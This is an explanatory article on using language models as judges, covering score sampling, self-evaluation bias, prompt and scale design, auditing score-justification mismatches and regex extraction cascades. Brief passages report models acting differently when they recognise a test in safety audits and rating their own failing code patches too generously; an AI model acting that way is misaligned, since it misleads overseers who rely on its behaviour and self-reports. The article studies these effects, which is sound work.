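# Using language models to score their own outputs: getting a number out of a written verdict, and checking it against human raters

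## What happens when a language model scores text

In LLM-as-a-judge, a large language model (LLM), called the judge, assesses a piece of text, usually text that a language model wrote. The person running the evaluation puts the text into a prompt, states what counts as good and asks for a verdict. The judge usually answers in prose, so someone has to turn that prose into a number or a label before averaging anything. This step is called extraction. When the judge is the same model that wrote the text, the process is called self-evaluation.

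Language models are used to score text because much of what they write has no single right answer. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, bases the choice of scoring method on the form of the answer. A program can compare strings if the only valid outputs are "positive" and "negative". Unit tests can check generated code. But a correct explanation can differ from the reference answer in its examples, order and wording, and exact matching would then give it zero. People can grade such answers, but this takes time and money. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, though Raschka would still compare it with a smaller set of human-reviewed answers before using it at scale.

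### Where the practice came from

Researchers developed the idea of scoring text with language models in 2022 and 2023. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists Constitutional AI as an early form. In this 2022 training method from Anthropic, a model criticizes and compares answers using written principles. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) asked nine GPT models to score translated sentences. The smallest gave no meaningful replies, and two somewhat larger ones did little better than guessing. When given a human translation for reference, GPT-4 put pairs of translation systems in the same order as professional annotators 89.8% of the time, more often than any established metric in the comparison. G-Eval, which computes scores from token probabilities, appeared the same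 year. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

Researchers quickly adopted language models as judges. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation and found such judges in under 1% of those from before 2023 and 46% of those from 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against people. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 7 studies in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

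Judges now also help train models. Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward answers that earn a higher reward, and a judge's score can serve as the reward when no program can check the answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several judges at once for this purpose. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a run of 50 training steps in which the judge cost about $12.

Safety testing also relies on judge models. Anthropic has used Petri, an open-source toolbox in which a judge model scores transcripts for misaligned behavior, in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it too. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and acted on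 it, and 43% scored 6 or higher. With a cut-off like that, whether a transcript counts can depend on whether the judge writes "5" or "6".

### A score is a piece of text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given all the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1 and are called the next-token distribution. Software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

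A language model generates a score the same way it generates any other word. Suppose a model acting as a judge has written "I would rate this answer" and the distribution for the next token gives 2 a probability of 0.05, 3 a probability of 0.50, 4 a probability of 0.35 and 5 a probability of 0.10. If the software samples from this distribution, about half of all runs will give a 3 and about a third will give a 4. Someone who runs the judge once and gets a 4 can't tell from that score that a 3 was more likely. Because the score continues a text, it depends on the wording of the prompt and on whatever the judge has already written, as well as on the answer under review.

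A model's scores partly reflect its habits in writing numbers. When Kocmi and Federmann asked GPT-4 for a score from 0 to 100 without a reference translation, about three in five of its scores were exactly 95. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) likewise found that model scores clustered on whole numbers and on the midpoint of the scale. The probabilities of different scores still shift with the quality of the text, or GPT-4 could not have ranked translation systems as well as it did.

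A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which in the example above is the 3. Higher settings make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten scores per response at a temperature of 0.7 and found that at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the most frequent score for that response. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench conversations with the same prompt and settings. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

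Setting the temperature to zero makes scores more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. In an audit of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributed between 38% and 100% of the variance between reruns to the sampling temperature, depending on the judge. Only one of the 11 judges was fully repeatable at zero. The audit also found that temperature hardly changed each judge's harshness or leniency, so a repeatable score could still be too low or too high. Haldar and Hockenmaier had their judges label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the source article. Turning sampling off gave slightly lower accuracy than an average single sampled run, and a majority vote over three sampled runs was more accurate than either by one to three percentage points.

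### The three forms of judging

Most judging prompts ask the model to rate one text, choose between two texts, or make a decision on each item of a rubric (a list of separate criteria). The examples below all use answers to the question "Why do leaves change color in autumn?"

| Form | Example prompt | Example verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Rate this answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and clarity. Explain briefly, then give the score. | Accurate and readable, but thin on detail. Score: 3 |
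| Choice | Which of these two answers is better, A or B? You may call a tie. | B explains what happens to chlorophyll and A does not. Verdict: B |
| Rubric | Does the answer state that chlorophyll breaks down? Give a reason, then true or false. | The second sentence states it. True |

Zheng and colleagues published prompts for rating and comparing answers, and current prompts still resemble them. Their rating prompt tells the model to give a short explanation and then a number from 1 to 10 in double square brackets, which a script can find easily. Their comparison prompt calls for a letter in the same brackets, with A or B for the better answer and C for a tie. The 2026 textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* prints similar templates for both.

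Scoring 20 models takes 20 ratings per question, while comparing every pair takes 190 verdicts. But a rating may miss a small difference between two good answers that a side-by-side comparison would reveal. The verdict in a comparison can also depend on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped them. GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1's in 23.8%. To correct for this, they propose asking twice, once in each order, and counting a win only when both verdicts agree.

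Either form can give the judge a reference answer. In one test, GPT-4 judged answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer.

A rubric divides the judgment into smaller ones. In the most finely divided form, which Chen and colleagues call "atomic", each criterion is either met or not met. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, works this way and attaches points to each criterion. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reuses its grading prompt, which requires an explanation and a true-or-false field. The judge may answer "true" only if the response satisfies every part of the criterion. A program then adds up the points, so the judge never writes an overall score. An answer that meets three of five equally weighted criteria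 gets 60%. This method requires many verdicts. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, against 41,180 criteria, and sent each criterion to GPT-4.1 as a separate request.

### Three kinds of self-evaluation

"The model graded its own answers" can describe different set-ups. A user may ask a model for an answer and then ask how good it was in the same conversation, where the answer appears as the model's own earlier turn. Alternatively, a script may paste the answer into a new conversation without naming its author, so that the model receives it like any other text from a user. People also use "self-evaluation" more loosely, for a model rating the output of another model from the same family, such as one version of Claude rating another's answers.

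A model can judge its own work less accurately in the conversation that produced it than in a fresh one. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write and rate code patches, and used tests to establish which patches worked. Ratings from a fresh conversation separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When a model rated its patch in the same response that produced it, the figure fell to 0.89, mostly because the model rated failing patches more generously. Stating who wrote the patch had much less effect. In a test on insecure code, average ratings from fresh conversations typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author.

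Khullar and colleagues also found that the effect often disappeared when another model had written the text in the model's turn. An evaluator who tests a judge only on examples it didn't write can therefore miss the effect.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Favoritism toward siblings, the other models in the judge's family, is a related but separate effect. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated the two separately and found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their siblings, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never score their own outputs, so any favoritism that study detects must be at the family level. Other designs, such as that of *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, do not separate the two effects. *CAREBench* found modest leniency toward the judge's own family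 across 7,489 decisions, but its variable marks every response from that family.

### From the prompt to the result

A published score passes through several steps. A prompt produces a written verdict, extraction turns the verdict into a number, the evaluator averages many such numbers, and at best someone compares the result with human ratings. Suppose that a judge, asked to rate the answer about autumn leaves from 1 to 5, writes this:

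> I looked at 5 criteria. The explanation is clear and names the main cause, but a 4 would need sources. I settle on 3/5.

The score a language model gives a text depends partly on the prompt. If the prompt doesn't mention accuracy, the score might not take sources into account, and a different scale might put the same text at a different relative position. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numerical range in the prompt, then converted all scores to a common scale. Compared with the scores from an ordinary five-point scale, 14.2% moved by more than 10 points on the common scale and 5.7% by more than 20.

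The model also samples its written verdict, so a second run might skip the remark about sources and end on 4/5. Each token depends on the text before it, so once the model has written the sentence about what a 4 would need, it is less likely to end on a 4.

Extraction can then lose the 3. A script that takes the first number returns 5, the count of criteria, and one that takes the last number returns the 5 from "/5". A script that looks for a digit after the word "Score" finds nothing, so extraction fails. Kocmi and Federmann took the first number whenever an explanation followed the score. This worked for their judges because the score came first, but it fails on a judge that reasons before it scores. Even a correctly extracted 3 can be converted to a percentage in more than one way. Dividing by 5 gives 60%, while setting 1 to 0% and 5 to 100% gives 50%.

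Averaging hides such errors without removing them. If ten answers each receive a 3 and the script reads two of those scores as 5, the mean is 3.4, which places the model above another whose true mean is 3.2. The evaluator also needs a rule for verdicts the script can't read. Nine 3s and one unreadable verdict average 3.0 if the evaluator drops the unreadable one and 2.7 if the evaluator counts it as zero. *JHealthBench-L* retries an unreadable reply up to ten times, then records it as missing and excludes the case from that model's score.

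Scores contain some noise even when they are extracted cleanly. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran its judge ten times on 200 items per task and found that the uncertainty in the mean scores was about as large as the typical gaps between neighboring models in the ranking. It recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

When a judge's scores are compared with human ratings, earlier mistakes, such as extracting the wrong number, can look like errors of judgment. If a human rater also gave the leaf answer a 3 but the script returned 5, the judge looks two points too lenient, even though its written verdict matched the human's. The result also depends on the measure used. Cohen's kappa, unlike plain percentage agreement, discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce. It matters, too, whether the comparison is between whole systems or individual sentences.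 When GPT-4 scored translations without a reference, it gave most of them a 95. Kocmi and Federmann averaged these scores for each system, and the averages put pairs of systems in the human order 87.6% of the time, because better systems received more 95s. On individual sentences, the same scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of only 0.31 to 0.41, where 1 would mean an identical order.

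## Asking for a score: the justification and the rating scale

Anyone writing a judging prompt has to decide where to put the justification and what scale to use for the score. Either choice can change the score even when the judge, the criteria and the text being scored stay the same.

### Before the score, after it or not at all

A judge model can write its justification before the score, after it, or not at all. The justification can influence the score only if it comes first, in which case it can also narrow the spread of the score probabilities.

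Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested how this choice affects agreement with people. Their only judge was GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. It rated 1,600 news summaries from a dataset called SummEval on four qualities, each from 1 to 5, and 360 chatbot replies from a dataset called Topical-Chat. Both datasets came with human ratings. Chiang and Lee wrote four versions of the final instruction, drew 20 replies per item for each version and averaged the scores. They then computed the Pearson correlation with the average human rating, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a perfect rising line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. These are the results for the summaries:

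| Prompt form | What the judge has to write | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | A number and nothing else | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Free text | An answer to a question such as "How coherent is the summary?", in any form | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Rate-explain | A number, then the reasons for it | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Analyze-rate | A short analysis, then a number | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

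Oddly, scores from the rate-explain prompt correlated better with human ratings than score-only ones on all four summary qualities, even though GPT-3.5 chose the number before writing the explanation. The same happened on Topical-Chat, where the correlation for groundedness (whether a reply uses the fact supplied to the chatbot) rose from 0.36 to 0.58. GPT-3.5 mostly answered the free-text prompt with a bare number, as it did with the score-only prompt, yet the free-text scores correlated better with human ratings on three of the four summary qualities.

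Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating picks one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ones. The free-text result suggests a simpler explanation, that telling this model to give only scores may have made its ratings worse, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

Chiang and Lee found no significant difference between asking the model to explain before scoring and asking it to explain afterwards, and they advised always asking for an explanation. Scores given with an explanation also depended less on the sampling temperature. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, the correlation with human ratings of coherence fell from 0.64 to 0.59 with analyze-rate, the prompt that asks for the explanation first. It fell from 0.45 to 0.36 with the G-Eval prompt, which asks for only a score and includes evaluation steps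 written by the model.

Some newer judges behave differently from GPT-3.5. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, decide whether medical and scientific answers met the criteria of a rubric. They compared the judges' decisions with the majority vote of three stronger models, not with human labels. Putting the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. It also made the judges more lenient than explaining first did. They recognized more of the criteria that an answer met, but wrongly passed more of those it didn't. Verdicts without any explanation were the most repeatable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a weak judge sometimes writes an inaccurate explanation and then bases a wrong verdict on it.

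### When reasoning hurts

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that more reasoning sometimes makes judging worse, as we would expect if a bad explanation can mislead a judge. The study tested 16 small judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 64,824 judgments per configuration. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and labeled the solution correct or incorrect. A program determined the right verdict by comparing the solution's final answer with the reference.

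In the quick condition, the judge was limited to 10 tokens and replied with a single word. In the other condition, it could use up to 8,192 tokens and reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. Thirteen of the judges ran under both conditions. The other three always reason before answering, so they used up the 10 tokens before reaching a verdict.

On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges were more accurate with the quick verdict, while 8 of the 13 were more accurate with reasoning on general tasks, which test common sense and common misconceptions. The table gives the accuracy of five judges on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.

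| Judge | MATH, 10 tokens | MATH, 8,192 tokens | WinoGrande, 10 tokens | WinoGrande, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.8% | 58.6% | 48.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 91.3% | 79.5% | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% | 92.7% | 71.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1% | 89.4% | 91.6% | 75.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 92.1% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 92.7% |

Laddha and colleagues attribute the split to the task. When a reference answer is available, judging a mathematics solution mostly means matching two numbers or formulas, and more reasoning adds chances for error. But the judge matters too. The five judges that gained from reasoning on mathematics all had 3 billion parameters or fewer, while every larger judge did better with the quick verdict. On WinoGrande, Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 points by reasoning, while Qwen3-4B gained 23.

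The two prompts also differed in their instructions, not only in the length of the reply. The quick prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, and the long prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. This difference in instructions may explain some of the difference in results, because a judge that checks every step can reject a solution whose final answer is right.

These results also don't carry over directly to ratings of open-ended text, which has no reference answer to check against. In the same study, the judges scored SummEval summaries from 1 to 5. Phi-4 reached a rank correlation of 0.52 with human ratings, and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, reached 0.48. On MT-Bench conversations the reasoning version was far ahead, at 0.57 against 0.21, but the reference scores there came from two large language models rather than from people.

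Quick verdicts are much cheaper, though by less than the token limits of 10 and 8,192 suggest. Laddha and colleagues put the saving at nearly 800-fold, but that leaves out the cost of reading the prompt. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and each output token costs four times as much as an input token, a judge that uses all 8,192 output tokens costs about 32 times as much as one that uses 10.

### Explanations and consistency

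A justification might also make a judge more consistent, whether or not it makes the judge more accurate. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using 650 questions with six answers each. Thirteen judges compared every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted how often the two verdicts conflicted. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of different ability, while in the hard set, all six came from one model and were close in quality.

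With the standard prompt, the judges wrote an explanation and then a verdict. With a second prompt, they gave only the verdict. On the easy set, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent without the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B contradicted itself on 36% of pairs instead of 22%, but the change was small for most judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from 7.2% to 8.2%.

On the hard set, seven judges became less consistent without the explanation and six became more consistent. Qwen3-30B's share of inconsistent pairs rose from 41% to 65%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 47% to 35%. Feng and colleagues take this to mean that weaker judges need the explanation and the best ones don't. Their figures support this only loosely. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker judges on this set, had fewer inconsistent pairs without explanations (42%, down from 50%), and GPT-5-Chat had slightly more.

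A judge can also be consistent without agreeing with people. For example, a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent. Among the 13 judges, the more consistent ones also made fewer errors on questions with known answers, but this doesn't show that changing a judge's prompt to make it more consistent also makes it more accurate.

For open-ended ratings, the evidence favors asking for some justification, if only because a person can then see what the judge considered, but it doesn't settle whether the justification should come before or after the score. When the judge only needs to check an answer against a reference, a one-word verdict is a sensible first choice for all but the smallest judge models. In either case, the evaluator can try two or three versions of the prompt on about a hundred human-rated items before running the full set. This takes much less work than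 redoing the full set after a wrong choice.

### Choosing the scale

A rating scale limits how many levels of quality a judge can distinguish. If a judge marks five equally weighted criteria as met or not met, an answer can receive only six different totals. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 in whole numbers allows 51. The extra values help only if the judge uses them to mark real differences in quality. It may not, as with the GPT-4 judge that gave most translations a 95.

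Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false and 0-to-10 scoring on the same criteria. The 0-to-10 scale produced fewer ties between answers to the same question in all eight settings. They also used the scores as rewards for training other models. Ties are a problem there because the training method depends on differences in score between answers. The 0-to-10 scale led to a better trained model in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 when the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, gave the scores.

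The longer scale did not make the judgments more accurate overall. Accuracy, measured against the three reference models, rose in three of four settings for the small judge and fell in all four for GPT-OSS-20B.

Repeated ratings on the 0-to-10 scale agreed with each other more closely than repeated true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, but the way Zhang and colleagues calculated agreement partly explains this. A judge that moves from 6 to 7 gets 0.9 out of 1 for agreement, while one that switches from true to false gets zero. A judge that is unsure about a borderline answer therefore looks more consistent on the 0-to-10 scale, even if its uncertainty is the same. The order of the reply may also have differed, because the rating template lists the score before the explanation and the true-or-false template lists the explanation first.

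How the prompt describes the scale can matter as much as the number of points on it. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023) had an early version of GPT-3.5 rate the SummEval summaries from 1 to 5, then added definitions of the four qualities to the prompt. With the definitions, the rank correlation with human ratings across all summaries rose from 0.43 to 0.48 for consistency and from 0.45 to 0.48 for relevance. It barely changed for coherence and fell from 0.41 to 0.34 for fluency.

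The definitions also helped the model distinguish between qualities. Without them, its fluency and coherence scores had a correlation of 0.96, so the two scores carried almost the same information. With definitions, the correlation fell to 0.84.

Adding instructions sometimes made the model's scores agree less with human ratings. When Gao and colleagues added step-by-step directions to the definitions, correlations across all summaries dropped below those of the original short prompt on all four qualities. The model's ranking of the summarization systems also agreed much less with the human ranking. For consistency, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.83 to −0.15. The steps may not be the only cause, since the longer prompt also asked the model to imagine being a human annotator. In a separate test, a system message giving the model that role cut the same correlation to 0.01.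 In Chiang and Lee's tests, evaluation steps that the model wrote for itself raised correlations for three of the four summary qualities and lowered the one for fluency.

An evaluator who plans to compare the judge with people should give both the same scale and the same definitions. Chiang and Lee noticed that G-Eval's published prompt for fluency used a scale from 1 to 3, while the human raters had scored from 1 to 5 using different criteria. When GPT-3.5 analyzed summaries before rating them, this mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings. Converting the scores to a five-point scale afterwards wouldn't fix this, because the judge and the people would still have applied different standards.

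A rubric can also keep the standard the same for every answer to a question. Feng and colleagues had a judge write its own rubric once per question and then apply it to every pair of answers. Contradictions after swapping the order of the answers fell by 16.1%. They conclude that without a fixed rubric, judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. The improvement is in consistency, which a judge could also achieve with a bad rubric.

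Checking all the criteria of a rubric in one request saves money, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The small judge also became more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those in the first and middle parts of the list. The stronger judge changed much less, so the saving may be worthwhile with a capable judge.

No choice of scale guarantees that a judge's ratings will match its own comparisons. Feng and colleagues had each judge score every answer twice, averaged the two scores and checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison. On the easy set, the scores of the best judge, GPT-5-Chat, matched its comparisons on 78% of pairs. On the hard set, no judge exceeded 42%. Ties may account for some of this, since neither answer in a tied pair scores higher. For choosing between two similar answers, asking for a direct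 comparison is safer than comparing their ratings.

### Checking the number against the justification

Even with a well-chosen scale, a judge model can write a justification that doesn't fit its score. It might write that an answer leaves out the main cause and then give it 5 out of 5. It can also identify a real error and still give a higher score than human raters would. If the justification comes after the score, it can't have influenced the score, and the model may be writing reasons to fit a number it has already given.

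A second model can check for such mismatches. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as an auditor, giving it the original answer, the criterion, and the judge's explanation and verdict for each judgment. The auditor decided whether the explanation supported the verdict and returned true or false.

Under the auditor's prompt, the explanation for a "true" verdict must support every required part of the criterion, while the explanation for a "false" verdict need only identify one part that is missing, contradicted or poorly supported. Suppose the criterion is "states that chlorophyll breaks down and that other pigments become visible". If the judge writes that the answer covers chlorophyll but not other pigments, and then marks the criterion as met, the auditor should flag that combination of explanation and verdict. It should also flag an explanation too vague to support either verdict.

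For scores from 0 to 10, the auditor checks whether the number reasonably summarizes the explanation. It allows small differences, since "partly covers the point" could mean 5 or 6. The prompt also includes an instruction not to flag a pair just because the auditor would have graded the answer differently. Without that instruction, the auditor could easily act as a second judge, and its flags would then measure disagreement between two models instead of a mismatch between the score and the explanation in one reply.

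The auditor found more mismatches with the 0-to-10 scale than with true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings. It also found fewer mismatches in seven of eight settings when the verdict came before the explanation. Checking all criteria in one request substantially increased mismatches for the small judge and had mixed effects for GPT-OSS-20B.

The advantage of putting the verdict first should be interpreted cautiously, because a model that has already given its verdict can write an explanation to fit it. A low mismatch rate then shows that the judge can defend its verdicts, but not that it reached them for the stated reasons.

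A score and explanation that match can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues read a sample of GPT-3.5's replies and found that the explanations generally agreed with the scores but were not necessarily correct. In one case, the model pointed out that a summary wrongly credited a footballer with a goal, and gave the summary 2 out of 5 for faithfulness to the article. All three human experts gave it a 1. An auditor would probably accept the model's reply, because a low score fits a serious error.

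An analyst who finds scores that don't match their explanations should first check the judge's original text and correct any extraction errors. If the judge did write 5 with a harshly critical explanation, the analyst should keep the 5 in the main results and flag the case. Replacing it with a number inferred from the explanation would mix two scoring methods, and the explanation could be wrong rather than the score.

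The auditor makes mistakes too, and when real mismatches are rare, most of its flags can be false alarms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 judgments have a real mismatch, and the auditor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 27 real mismatches and about 49 sound judgments. A person should therefore read the flagged cases, or a random sample if there are many, along with some that the auditor passed.

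Confirmed mismatches mostly add noise if they are spread evenly over the models being compared and go in both directions. But if the judge keeps giving one model high scores with critical explanations, that model's average is too high and the ranking may be wrong. The analyst can check this by calculating the results with and without the affected cases, then report both along with the mismatch rate. If the ranking changes, the judge needs a better prompt or a human check before anyone relies on the result.

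### A prompt that makes the score easy to find

The following prompt asks for the justification first, labels every point on the scale and puts the score on a line of its own.

```
Rate the answer below for accuracy and clarity.

5 = every statement is correct and a newcomer could follow it
4 = correct, with one minor omission or unclear sentence
3 = mostly correct, but an important point is missing
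2 = contains a serious error
1 = mostly wrong or impossible to follow

The question was: [question]
The answer to rate is: [answer]

First explain your rating in two or three sentences. Do not
write any digits in the explanation. Then end with one line in
exactly this form, replacing N with a whole number from 1 to 5:

FINAL_SCORE: N

Write nothing after that line.
```

The marker FINAL_SCORE is unlikely to appear anywhere else in the reply, so a script can search for it instead of guessing which number is the score. The ban on digits and the lack of a "/5" at the end remove competing numbers like those in the verdict on the autumn-leaves answer. The letter N takes the place of a sample score, which a judge could copy.

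Judges don't always follow such instructions. Some write "FINAL_SCORE: 3.5" or put the line in bold, and the script has to handle these variations or count the reply as an extraction failure. The token limit also has to leave room for the last line. A judge that reaches the limit mid-explanation never writes a score, and a long hidden reasoning phase can use up the limit before the visible reply begins. Putting the score line first keeps a long explanation from cutting it off, but doesn't help with hidden reasoning. It also means the judge has to choose the number before writing the explanation.

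## Extracting scores with pattern-matching scripts

The method that takes the least computation to get a score out of a written verdict is a script that searches the text for a number in an expected place. The script runs in a fraction of a second and always gives the same result for the same verdict. But it only compares characters, so it can return a number that isn't the score.

### Regular expressions

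A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes the text to search for. Most characters in a pattern stand for themselves, so `Score` matches the word "Score" wherever it occurs. Some combinations have a special meaning:

| Piece | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `\d` | Any single digit |
| `\d+` | One or more digits in a row |
| `[1-5]` | A single digit from 1 to 5 |
| `\s*` | Any number of spaces, including none |
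| `\b` | The edge of a word or number |
| `^` and `$` | The start and end of a line, if the script turns on multi-line matching |
| `( )` | The part of the match that the script should return |

The pattern `Score:\s*(\d)` matches the word "Score", a colon, optional spaces, and one digit. It returns 4 from "Score: 4" but nothing from "score: 4", because matching is case-sensitive unless the script turns this off. It returns 1 from "Score: 10", because `\d` matches one digit and nothing in the pattern requires the number to end there. Replacing `\d` with `\d+` makes it return 10.

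If the prompt asks the judge to end with a line such as "FINAL_SCORE: 3", the script can use a stricter pattern. The pattern `^FINAL_SCORE: ([1-5])$` matches that line only if it contains nothing else. It doesn't match "FINAL_SCORE: 3.5" or "FINAL_SCORE: 10", so the script records a failure. Without the `$`, the script would extract 3 and 1. The pattern also rejects a correct score line in bold, but the script can delete asterisks before it searches.

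A reply can contain several matches, so the script needs a rule for choosing one. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated gains and losses on a scale from −50 to +50. For chat models, the script took the last number in the reply, which allows for a preamble. For a base model, which continues the text it receives, the script took the first number, because the prompt stopped where the rating should begin. A base model can keep writing after its rating, so later numbers may be unrelated to it. When ratings can be negative, the pattern also has to match a minus sign, because `\d+` would extract 20 from −20.

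### A published cascade

Judges don't always use the format the prompt asks for, so many scripts try several patterns in order. This arrangement is called a cascade. Laddha and colleagues published one for scores from 1 to 5, which looks for:

1. the last boxed number, such as `\boxed{3}` or `\boxed{3/5}`
2. the last number in bold, such as `**3**`
3. the last number in double square brackets, such as `[[3]]`
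4. a labeled score, such as "score: 3" or "rating: 3", or a phrase such as "3 out of 5"
5. the last whole number from 1 to 5 that stands on its own anywhere in the reply

The script stops at the first step that gives a number from 1 to 5, and returns no score if none does. It tries the most distinctive formats first because almost any reply can contain a stray 2 or 3, while a judge is unlikely to write `\boxed` by accident. That command comes from the typesetting language LaTeX, where it draws a box around a final answer.

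Laddha and colleagues use a similar cascade of six steps to extract verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect". The final step takes whichever of the two words occurs last. Because "incorrect" contains "correct", this step has to ignore "correct" when "in" comes directly before it. It would still classify "not correct" as "correct".

Another version handles replies that rate a summary on four qualities at once. The formats it accepts include a bare list such as (3,2,2,3). If a judge listed the qualities in a different order, the script would attach scores to the wrong qualities, and a range check would not catch the error because every number would still be in range.

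### Eight verdicts

The table below shows the results of applying the five-step cascade to eight invented verdicts on the answer about autumn leaves. The prompt called for a score from 1 to 5. Here, a number stands on its own if no letter, digit or underscore touches it, and "3/5" counts as "3 out of 5" only if it is in a box.

| Verdict | Step | Script returns | Judge meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, but leaves out the other pigments. `\boxed{3}` | 1 | 3 | 3 |
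| Clear and correct. `**Score: 4**` | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A 4 would need sources. I settle on 3/5. | 5 | **5** | 3 |
| It names `**2**` causes and explains both. Score: 4 | 2 | **2** | 4 |
| Score: 2. On reflection, the part about chlorophyll is right, so I raise this to 4. | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Thin on causes. Score: 4/10 | 4 | **4** | 4 on a ten-point scale |
| The answer has 2 weak points. First, it never explains why the | 5 | **2** | No score written |
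| I would give this four out of five. | None | Nothing | 4 |

The script reads two of the eight verdicts correctly, returns a wrong number for five and finds no score in one. The examples are deliberately awkward, so these proportions aren't typical. Still, a log of the run would contain seven scores, with nothing to indicate which five are wrong.

Changing the order of the steps fixes some errors and causes others. If the script started by looking for the last number, it would extract the correct score from both the verdict with the bold 2 and the one with the revised score. But it would return 5 for "Score: 3, because a 5 would need sources."

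A wrong score is therefore worse than a missing one, because the analyst can count and investigate missing scores, but a wrong score goes into the average like any other. A script that accepts only the exact line specified in the prompt would return no score for any of the eight verdicts, and the analyst would see that the judge was not following the format. Loosening the pattern extracts more scores, but some of the additional ones will be wrong.

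### How the errors show up in the data

Some errors leave traces that an analyst can find without reading every reply:

| Error | Example | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Number cut short | "Score: 10" becomes 1 | No 10s at all, and some 1s with glowing justifications |
| Wrong scale | "4/5" on a ten-point scale becomes 4 or 5 | One judge seems unusually harsh, and a slash follows many of its scores |
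| Number quoted from the rubric | "A 7 requires sources" becomes 7 | Too many scores equal to a number in the prompt |
| Revised score | "Score: 2 ... I raise this to 4" becomes 2 | Two or more possible scores in one reply |
| Decimal cut short | "Score: 3.5" becomes 3 | No halves in the results, although the replies contain them |
| Score in words | "four out of five" gives nothing | Failures concentrated in one judge or one version of the prompt |
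| Reply cut off | Nothing, or a stray digit | Replies that stop exactly at the token limit |

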